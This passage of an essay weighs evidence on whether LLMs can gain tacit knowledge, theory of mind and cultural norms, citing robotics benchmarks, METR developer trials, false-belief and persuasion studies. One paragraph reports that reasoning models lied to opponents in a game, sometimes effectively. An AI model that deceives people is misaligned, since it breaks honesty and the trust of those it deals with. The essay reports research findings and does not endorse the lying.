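Denning calls this the representation problem. He thinks larger LLMs will not solve it, because they handle only words, and words get their meaning from tacit knowledge that the words do not contain.

He names five domains of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills such as playing the violin, and a society's culture and history. People can easily state almost any single piece of common sense when asked, such as that a mug will break on a stone floor but probably not on carpet. A violinist, however, could never give a full account of bowing. An obstacle to learning one of these kinds of knowledge may therefore not apply to the other.

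Denning's evidence about common sense comes from Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Programs called expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists, were failing because they lacked facts too obvious for anyone to mention. Lenat's team set out to write those facts down. After 40 years they had 25 million entries, but expert systems still lacked common sense. Denning concludes that people cannot state much of what makes them experts.

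*Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, an essay in The New Atlantis, shows why a list of common-sense facts would never end. The writer's coffee mug weighs less than Saturn, would make a poor birthday present and played no part in the French Revolution. People work out facts like these when they need them rather than storing them, so a machine would need some way to do the same. It would also have to know which facts matter. When a draught blows through the window, all that matters about the mug is that it can hold down the papers, and the writer never considers using the crumbs on the table.

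Cyc is good evidence that people can't give a machine common sense by typing it in, but we can't infer much from it about machines that acquire knowledge some other way. An LLM, for example, can learn about breakage from the many passages in its training text where people drop things, without anyone writing an entry about mugs and carpets.

Denning also argues that each assumption behind a conversation rests on earlier conversations, which had contexts of their own, in a pattern he calls "endless and fractal". Suppose someone in an office warns against "another Leeds", meaning a failed office move. The move upset people because of a promise made two years before, which mattered because of an earlier round of redundancies. Nobody could write down all of this context, but a new employee who hears only about the failed move will understand the warning. People understand each other despite finite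 memories and short lives, so understanding must require only part of the chain, and how much depends on the task.

### Polanyi, Dreyfus and the limits of rules

In a column he co-wrote for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Denning quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We know more than we can tell." Polanyi's best-known example was recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't say how they do it.

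The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this kind of observation to argue against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when researchers were trying to program intelligence as explicit rules. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 column by Denning and John Arquilla in Communications of the ACM, recounts his argument. Dreyfus held that experts mostly don't follow rules, and that even when they can state one, they can't say how they know it applies. A doctor may have a rule that pain in the chest and left arm suggests a heart attack, but if her patient spent yesterday carrying furniture, she has to decide how much that matters. A second rule could tell her when to apply the first, but then she would need a third to tell her when to apply the second. Eventually she has to rely on a sense of the situation that comes from experience.

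Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five levels of skill, from beginner to expert. A beginning driver follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a set speed. An expert driver changes gear without thinking about it. The brothers concluded that machines could not become experts, because experts don't rely on rules and machines have no biological bodies.

Dreyfus was right about the programs of the time, and the difficulty he described helps explain why expert systems disappointed. But he also claimed, as Lowney (2026) notes in *The Rise of the Machine*, that computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on skills nobody can set out as instructions. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Their engineers never found a complete set of instructions for driving, and relied heavily on networks trained on recorded driving.

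### From rules to examples

The weak point in Denning's argument is the word "encode", which can mean either putting knowledge into words or formulas, or storing it in a physical form. The first is impossible for tacit knowledge by definition, but a violinist's nervous system must already do the second somehow. Denning says that how people hold tacit knowledge is "largely a mystery", beyond the fact that it is embodied. If so, he has no basis for saying that only a human body can hold it. He even warns that neural networks will develop tacit knowledge of their own that people can't read, which concedes that a machine can hold knowledge nobody has put into words.

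Imitation learning is one way for a machine to get such knowledge from people. Someone performs a task, often by steering the robot remotely, while the system records what the cameras see and how the robot moves. A network then learns to predict the person's movements from the images. For the force of a grip, the loss could be:

loss = (predicted force − demonstrated force)²

Suppose the person holds an egg with a force of 2 newtons and the untrained network outputs 5, for a loss of 9. Training adjusts the weights, and after many examples the network might output 2.2, for a loss of 0.04. If the recordings also include tomatoes, wine glasses and hammers, the network can learn to hold fragile-looking things gently, including some that were not in the recordings. Nobody had to state this rule, and the demonstrator may not have been able to.

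People pass on skills in much the same way. Denning himself writes in his column that know-how comes only through practice, often with the help of a coach. A violin student has no written description of good bowing to work from either, so she watches, tries, hears the result and tries again. That nobody can describe a skill is no reason to think that a learner, human or machine, can't acquire it.

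People's writing reveals a good deal that they couldn't explain, and LLMs can learn from it. For example, English speakers write "a lovely little old table" and almost never "an old little lovely table", though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. An LLM picks up the order from the sentences. The column also suggests that LLMs may miss knowledge people are unaware of having, because LLMs learn from text and people can't write about such knowledge. This doubt is better founded for knowledge that leaves little trace in text, such as how a jar lid feels just before it gives.

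Go programs provided an early test, because Go players often choose moves by feel and struggle to justify them. A typical position has roughly 250 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead by brute force would mean examining about 250^10, or 10^24, sequences. AlphaGo used a network trained on human games to pick out the few moves worth considering. Keeping five at each step would leave fewer than ten million sequences. Denning and Arquilla mention that human players thought one of AlphaGo's decisive moves absurd, and they credit the move to superior searching. But the search was feasible only because the network had learned which moves were likely to matter. In Go, at least, a machine had learned the sense of relevance that Dreyfus said no rule could supply.

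Go is also an unusually easy setting for learning unwritten knowledge. The essay in *The New Atlantis* reviews a book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, who objects that games have fixed rules, a set objective and, in chess and Go, no hidden information. A street corner has no fixed rules or set objective, and some information there is hidden. AlphaGo shows that a machine can learn what people can't state, but it doesn't show how far such learning will go in a kitchen or a factory.

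### Robots in factories and simulated homes

Robots are a better test, because they depend on the performance skills that Denning thinks machines can't acquire. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (10 November 2026), Parada announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 physical tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported some of the results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). An earlier model had never managed to close the lid of a toolbox, and the new one succeeded 93% of the time. Success at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%. Most children can sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush, but the new model succeeded only 52% of the time, up from 0%.

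DeepMind also tried the model at working Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line. If 96% is the rate for each bracket, a set of ten would be complete only about 66% of the time (0.96^10), which may well be too low for a car factory.

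Denning and Arquilla wrote in 2022 that training in one context does not transfer to another. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, said the performance of its Apollo 2 robot fell only slightly when, after a few weeks of further training, it moved to the real production line. Cardenas has an interest in the product, but even a modest version of his claim is hard to reconcile with a general rule that skills don't transfer.

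General-purpose LLMs can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes, where the room, lighting and details were different. To do well, a model has to record what it learned in practice as words or code, then apply it in an unfamiliar room. A simulator leaves out some of the difficulty of handling real objects, which bend, slip and wear out.

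Robots have improved quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot evaluation company Playground, reports results on five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. LLMs now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of systems designed for robots. Robots are still slow and have yet to solve most tasks on real hardware. These are serious shortcomings, but gains like these would be unexpected if robots faced a barrier in principle.

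*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes a simulated contest in which an LLM recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Anyone could have put that missing knowledge into a short sentence. However, all four LLMs in the contest still did worse than a specialised robot model at complicated manipulation such as opening doors and pouring.

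### Facts that nobody recorded

Much of what AI systems lack at work is like the pot handles, in that someone could easily say it but nobody has. The hardest cases are local facts, which concern one firm, project or family and may exist only in a few people's heads. They are a narrower problem than Denning's because they can be encoded. In one respect they are also harder to get round, because a model cannot learn from general training what two people agreed on the telephone this morning.

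Suppose Maria, who runs a small architecture firm, tells her AI assistant: "Send the client the budget before the meeting." The assistant can read her files and calendar. Three things that she hasn't mentioned affect what it should do:

| Unstated fact | Could training provide it? | Could supplied documents? | Could a question to Maria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's copy should leave out the firm's profit margin | Probably | Yes, if earlier budgets are on file | Yes |
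| The client rang this morning to move the meeting from Thursday to Wednesday | No | No, the calendar still shows Thursday | Yes |
| The client has decided to drop the top floor but has told nobody | No | No | No |

The profit margin is the easy case, because a well-trained model is likely to have learned that firms commonly keep such figures from clients, and Maria's earlier budgets would confirm this.

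The new date is a harder problem. Maria would immediately tell the assistant if it asked, but it has no obvious reason to ask, because the calendar clearly shows a date that happens to be wrong. A colleague at the next desk would have overheard the call. Software that listened to Maria's calls could also pick up the date, though she might not want that, and a human assistant working from home would have the same problem as the AI. The office colleague's advantage comes from hearing the call, since understanding it takes no rare human ability.

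Neither an AI nor a human assistant could know about the client's secret decision, so both would send a budget for a building with too many floors. Missing information of this kind limits machines but gives people no advantage over them.

The assistant could ask about everything, but Maria would soon do the work herself. A sensible policy is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that an assumption is wrong, L is the cost of acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of the question. Say the calendar is wrong one time in 50, missing the deadline would cost three hours, and the question takes a minute. Then p × L is 180/50, or 3.6 minutes, and the assistant should ask. The difficulty lies in estimating p. How often Maria forgets to update her calendar is itself a local fact, which the assistant could learn only by keeping track of its mistakes or by being told. New employees have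 the same difficulty, and they usually get better at it over the first few months.

### A trial with experienced programmers

The code of a large software project records what the program does, but often not why somebody wrote it that way. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had an average of five years' experience with their own large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

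The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, the researchers in effect tossed a coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and versions of Claude from that period. The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

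and adjusted it for how long the developers had expected each task to take. S came out at +19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 when the developer could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Even after finishing, they thought it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five. One was implicit context. Developers said the AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the project, and one compared it to a new contributor. Another explained that the model couldn't tell that a particular line had to stay for the program to keep working with older data, and that this was hard to convey. The other four reasons were the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, and the unreliability of the AI's output, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its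 suggestions.

The trial doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from missing context. That explanation rests on what developers said, and the researchers call their analysis of causes speculative. AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well, which may be because private knowledge gave them an edge or because they were already quick at familiar work. The AI sometimes found local information that developers lacked. One developer reported that Cursor had found a useful testing function in the project "that I didn't even know existed".

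METR started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 developers from the first study and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained that many developers were by then reluctant to work without AI. In a survey, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The study therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most.

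METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger because of the missing tasks. If the returning developers really did go from slower to faster, implicit context was not a lasting obstacle, since the tools had improved while the history of the projects presumably remained unwritten.

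A newer design avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The participants weren't working on their own code, so they lacked the private knowledge that the developers in the 2025 trial had. The pilot therefore measures how much better the newer model is when the task comes with its context, but not how much of that gain would carry over to a ten-year-old project.

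In ordinary companies, people still have to check AI's work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the firms' output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. One possible reason is that the agents lacked context. The reviewer may be the only person who knows why an odd-looking line of code has to stay.

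## Reading other people's beliefs and intentions

People cope with unwritten knowledge partly by keeping track of who has it. A programmer who finds an odd line of code works out which colleague would know why it is there. Maria's assistant would serve her better if it could tell when she wrongly assumed it had been told about a phone call. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to predict what they will do. Negotiators, teachers and managers depend on this ability, so it is a good way to test the critics' more plausible claim, that some tasks need human understanding.

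### Stories about false beliefs

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test in 1983. In one version, Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to a green cupboard. Children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he still believes the chocolate is there, but young children tend to say green. According to Keller and Eisenmann, children develop a theory of mind between the ages of four and six. A child who simply reports where the chocolate is will fail the test, but passing it doesn't prove that a child is thinking about beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) that a child could pass by using a rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them.

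In another version of the false-belief test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she thinks it contains chocolate. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that LLMs did about as well as children on tests like these, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied that February with altered stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so the character could see the popcorn despite the label. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often answered the altered ones as if the character still had a false belief.

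The dispute continued through 2024. An assistant who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote forty new stories for him, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old would. James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on tests of understanding false beliefs and beat them on tests of understanding irony. Critics answered that the published tests were probably in its training data. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on a large set of questions that another team wrote from scratch. This suggests it could handle new stories, but less reliably than adults.

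Keller and Eisenmann also describe a later explanation for the failures with the transparent bag. Many of the errors went away when researchers stated that the character could see inside it. On this account, the models could represent beliefs but did not take into account that people can see into a transparent bag, perhaps because the models had only read about bags. The failure would then be less fundamental than Ullman thought, but it would still have misled anyone relying on the model, since reading people takes some knowledge of what they can see.

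### Harder stories and written reasoning

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers disagree about how much this helps. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave models the standard tests and new altered stories, because later models may have seen Ullman's altered stories in training. Models that reasoned in writing were less affected by changes to the story or the prompt. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably rather than to a new kind of social reasoning.

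*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results from comparing five reasoning models with four that answer directly, on three sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on one set and worse on another. Results were mixed on the third, HiToM, which tests understanding of what one character thinks another thinks. o3's score on HiToM fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. Some reasoning models improved markedly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests that they had been looking for the most likely option instead of working through the story.

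The harm from long reasoning may come partly from a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so some of them may have been cut off before they were complete.

A model can also recognise what someone believes but fail to use that to predict what they will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. Does she know that the milk is sour? Will she pay for it or complain? In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three fairly small open models on pairs of questions like these. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of the questions about mental states right but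 only 28.9% of those about behaviour, presumably because it let characters act on facts that only the reader knew. When reminded of the character's mental state, it got 63.2% of the behaviour questions right.

Stories can be made harder by nesting one belief inside another, but the extra layers may add less than they seem to. Say Ann and Ben both see a cake in a tin, and Ann then moves it to the fridge. Where does Ann think Ben thinks the cake is? If Ben watched her move it, the move settles both what Ann believes and what she thinks Ben believes. If Ben was out of the room, the move settles only Ann's own belief, and her belief about Ben goes back to the moment when they both saw the tin. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, measure this difference with what they call effective order:

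r = the number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, sₖ

Here k is the number of people in the chain, s₁ is the latest event that determines what the first person believes, s₂ is the latest event that determines what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on. In the example, r is 1 if Ben watched and 2 if he didn't. Only three of HiToM's 120 questions with four layers of belief had an r of 4, so a high score on the rest is weak evidence that a model can follow four layers.

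You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depended on a different event. Four recent models, answering directly, answered an average of 73.5% correctly with one layer and 20.0% with four. The best, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. In a small pilot, people got only about 9% right with four or five layers, though they had to answer from memory and the models did not.

The researchers also had an LLM list who had seen what and then used an ordinary program to look up the answers. This raised accuracy on the written narratives to 76.6%, compared with about 55% for other ways of prompting the same models. The models were evidently quite good at recording who saw what, and much of their difficulty was in combining the records.

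In all these tests, the model answers a question about someone's beliefs. But a negotiator has to notice, without being asked, that the other side is mistaken about something, and decide what to do about it.

### Acting on what others know

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) had models play a game in which the model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are opponents. The model reads an account of who put which objects in which containers and who left the room when. It then learns, for example, that B will have to name what is in the bag. A correct answer earns B's team one point. Before B answers, the model can tell a player something, ask a player something, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, while passing loses nothing.

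Suppose B left the room before someone swapped the apple in the bag for a ball. Telling B about the ball gains the team 0.5 points (1 for B's correct answer, minus 0.5 for telling), while passing gains nothing because B will say "apple". If B saw the swap, telling B wastes half a point. The model has to work out what B knows, but is never asked to state it.

Ackerman tested 28 LLMs and ten people. The people came from Slack channels about AI alignment, so their scores show that people can play the game, but not how well the public would do. Ackerman reports that models released before mid-2025 failed when they had to act without written reasoning, and that the best later models matched the human players at modelling others. The divide between older and newer models may be less sharp, since GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90% at judging whether a teammate's information was out of date in the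 paper's follow-up results. With written reasoning, even older models did well at modelling others.

Models had more trouble recognising their own ignorance. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, then the model's character leaves the room while the others, including B, stay. The model will have to say what is in the box. It should ask B, because someone may have moved the apple. When GPT-5 had to act at once, it chose to pass instead of asking B. When it could reason in writing first, it worked out that the others might have moved things and asked B. No model did notably better than chance on this task without written reasoning, but several recent ones reached human level with it.

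Ackerman then replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. Seven of the more capable models, still without written reasoning, improved from 53.2% to 91.9% on the task about their own knowledge. They could choose the right move once they had the list but often couldn't derive it from the story. Models that reason in writing usually produce a similar list for themselves, and a model that needs to do this can still win.

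The reasoning models also lied to opponents, sometimes effectively. Giving up half a point to mislead an opponent makes sense only if the opponent believes the truth, and models that could reason in writing were much better at recognizing when the opponent did. The most recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less often than their predecessors.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) reports a similar gap between using a belief and working it out. Models played repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs, some of which tried to predict the model's next choice. The researchers knew these programs' exact beliefs, so they could check the model's guesses about them. When GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's current belief, it made the best available choice 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. In a separate experiment, it had to infer the belief from earlier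 rounds, and its mean squared error was 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have had by always guessing 50%.

Hide-and-seek is a poor model of most social life, since a good opponent tries to be unpredictable. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation by having two copies of the same model each pick one of four words, without communicating, and try to pick the same one. Say one copy plays a chef and the other a gardener, and the words are "saucepan", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "herbs" is the sensible choice. If only the chef knows both jobs, they should both choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "time", which is unrelated to either job.

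Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 14 models, coordinated almost perfectly in the first two situations but struggled in the third unless prompted to think about what its partner knew. Most of the other models did poorly whenever knowledge was uneven or missing, often because one player chose the word tied to its own job. Two copies of one model tend to respond alike, so agreement should have been easier for them than for two strangers.

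One test also required models to plan how to change someone's belief. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making a character, Liam, wrongly believe that a clock was in the cupboard. A model could do this by bringing Liam into the room, putting the clock in the cupboard, sending him out and then taking the clock away. Other goals concerned what one character thinks another believes, and some required several beliefs to be in place at the end.

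Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 tasks each. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved a little under half of the goals that involved a false belief. The researchers also turned each goal into a story with questions. In 74 of the 440 false-belief tasks, GPT-5 brought about the right beliefs but got at least one of the matching questions wrong. Story tests can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

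GPT-5's success varied more than people's did when the researchers moved the same tasks to a different setting, such as a hotel or a wedding reception, which is a reason to doubt that it has one general skill. The characters were also unusually compliant, because they went wherever the model sent them without considering its reasons.

### Persuasion

Persuasion seems like a natural test of social understanding, because a good argument depends on what the listener knows and wants. Moore and colleagues designed a game to test whether a persuader uses such knowledge. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A from three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in total. The target doesn't know four of them and initially prefers another proposal, say C. If it learns two particular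 facts, it switches to A. If it learns everything, it switches to B, so a persuader who reveals all the facts loses.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that weighed the facts by fixed values, answered questions honestly and volunteered nothing. In the second, people played the target with values that the researchers assigned them. In the third, people judged the proposals by their own values. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it had to find out. The persuaders were either people or o3, which dates from April 2025. They succeeded this often:

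| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 couldn't see the program's knowledge and values, it did no better than chance, which the researchers put at 10%. Human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts per game. o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3, so it tended to keep talking after the point where it would have won.

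This habit did little harm with human targets, because they often said what they wanted without being asked and put up with irrelevant facts. In the second experiment, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games when the target's knowledge and values were hidden, yet it won about half of those games. Judged by their assigned values, the targets almost never chose worse than the program would have with the same information, so they were not simply fooled. The samples were small, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. With human targets, o3's lead was statistically significant only when it could see what the target knew and valued.

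The experiments make persuasion a doubtful test of social understanding, because o3 persuaded people about as well as human persuaders did, or better, while showing little sign of planning around what its listeners thought. They also count against the critics' premise, because o3 lacked something the human persuaders had, yet this did not measurably hurt its results with ordinary people. The same lack was a severe handicap against a guarded target, so o3 might have negotiated poorly with someone who reveals nothing. GPT-5's results with planned beliefs suggest that later models may do better, though Slater and colleagues' game involved no conversation.

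Models may also fail to use what they could easily notice. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, gave three LLMs the same questions along with one of six psychological profiles of the user. The replies were nearly identical across profiles. A good teacher would reassure a panicking student before answering, but answer a confident one directly. The study shows that the models did little with such differences without being told to, but not that they were unable to recognize them.

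### How two models solve the false-belief test

Games are harder to pass with a memorised answer than famous stories are, but researchers have to look inside a model to learn how it chose its move. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers fitted probes to two small models and could read off a character's belief separately from the actual state of the world, so the models evidently kept Maxi's view apart from the reader's.

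Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, went further by changing the computation, as Li's team had done with the Othello network. They worked mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B. They used three kinds of problem with the same structure:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
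- A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner then moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- In the programming language Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name. After a change to `a`, what does `b` contain?

Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list each record how things were before a change, so all three are out of date. There is no mismatch if Alice watches the truck move, if the photographer arrives after the change, or if `b` is just another name for `a`.

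Sahin and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on two versions of a problem, took the output of one head from the first and put it in place of the same head's output in the second. Suppose that in the second version Alice watches the truck go from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so the right answer is "Juniper". In the first version, the truck goes from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she is away, so the right answer is again "Juniper". A head that only passes on the answer should make no difference. A head that signals a mismatch should push the model towards the old location, "Elm". The researchers scored each head as

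s = (Elm − Juniper after the swap) − (Elm − Juniper before it)

where each street's name stands for the raw score that the model gives it as the next word. If Elm had 6 and Juniper 9 before the swap, and Elm has 9 and Juniper 8 after it, then s = 1 − (−3) = 4.

They found two largely separate groups of attention heads. One, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen's 48, responded to a mismatch between a record and the world. The other, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. The scores used to identify the mismatch heads had a similar pattern in all three kinds of problem, with a correlation of 0.87 between belief and code problems and 0.76 between belief and photograph problems.

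The researchers then took the average mismatch signal from one kind of problem and added it while the model worked on another. In stories about beliefs, the signal from photographs shifted the scores by 23.2 towards the other answer, compared with 20.9 for the stories' own signal and 15.6 for the signal from code. The signal from beliefs transferred less well to code, where it had only 36% of the effect of code's own signal.

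These results make it unlikely that the models relied on memorised versions of well-known stories, since Python lists have no people, cupboards or chocolate. They also suggest that the models passed the test without a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. People may have one. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which a region near the back of the right side of the brain responded more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though researchers dispute how specialised it is.

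Whether a general mechanism counts against understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means. If it means working as a human mind does, a difference in mechanism is relevant. Otherwise, it is hard to see why understanding beliefs should require a special mechanism. An accountant who uses the same arithmetic for wages and rent does not understand wages any less. Understanding that Alice is mistaken requires grasping that her beliefs can be out of date, and a mechanism that treats beliefs, photographs and copied lists alike, as things that can be out of date, captures this.

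But a belief, unlike an outdated photograph, also guides what a person does. When Alice goes to the food truck for tacos, what she does next depends on how hungry she is, whether she trusts the owner and what she concludes if she finds an empty kerb. A mismatch detector accounts for none of this. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models have other mechanisms that do, and they didn't test intentions, desires or beliefs about beliefs. Their stories followed three simple templates with only two possible answers each. The mechanism they found therefore explains how these models pass the classic test, but not how a model would deal with a person who has reasons to hide what she thinks.

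## Culture and social norms

People's reasons for hiding what they think often come from their culture. An employee may keep quiet when her boss makes a mistake, for example, because her colleagues would think it rude to correct him in public. Critics say that machines have no culture, and Denning counts a society's culture and history among the things people know but cannot write down.

Having a culture can mean knowing a community's norms, living by them as a member, or adding to the culture, for example by starting a custom or writing a song that others sing. A person can do one of these without the others. After ten years in a village, an anthropologist may know its wedding customs better than most of the villagers, but nobody expects her to provide a dowry. A teenager there may invent slang that everyone adopts and know almost nothing about weddings. Knowledge is the easiest of the three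 to test, and most experiments with LLMs test it.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4.5, an LLM from early 2025, could estimate how appropriate Americans find everyday behaviours, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The study used 555 scenarios, made by pairing 37 behaviours with 15 situations. In a survey from January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating for each scenario, then averaged its answers.

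They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error:

MAE = (|e₁ − a₁| + |e₂ − a₂| + … + |eₙ − aₙ|) / n

Here e is an estimate, a is the average rating for the same scenario, n is the number of scenarios, and the bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Someone who gives 8, 2 and 5 where the averages are 6.5, 2.5 and 6 is off by 1.5, 0.5 and 1, so their MAE is 1. The researchers calculated each participant's MAE from their ratings, then counted how many participants each model beat. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded.

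| Model | MAE | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favors the models, because they predicted the average rating while the participants gave their own views. Suppose half of all Americans would rate praying aloud on a bus a 3 and the other half a 7. The average is 5, so every participant is off by 2, even those who know exactly how opinion is split. A model that answers 5 makes no error, although no one holds that view.

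Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what society accepts. This is partly right, since a man who enjoys shouting in restaurants may still rate it as inappropriate. But they acknowledge that people and GPT-4.5 did different tasks, and suggest giving people the prediction task too. Their experiment shows that GPT-4.5 knew American norms very well, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4.5 knew them better than Americans did.

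GPT-4.5 was badly wrong about a few scenarios:

| Scenario | GPT-4.5's estimate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 3.02 | 7.72 |
| Reading in church | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| Running at a football game | 7.77 | 4.55 |
| Kissing at the movies | 7.41 | 4.57 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 1.27 | 4.00 |

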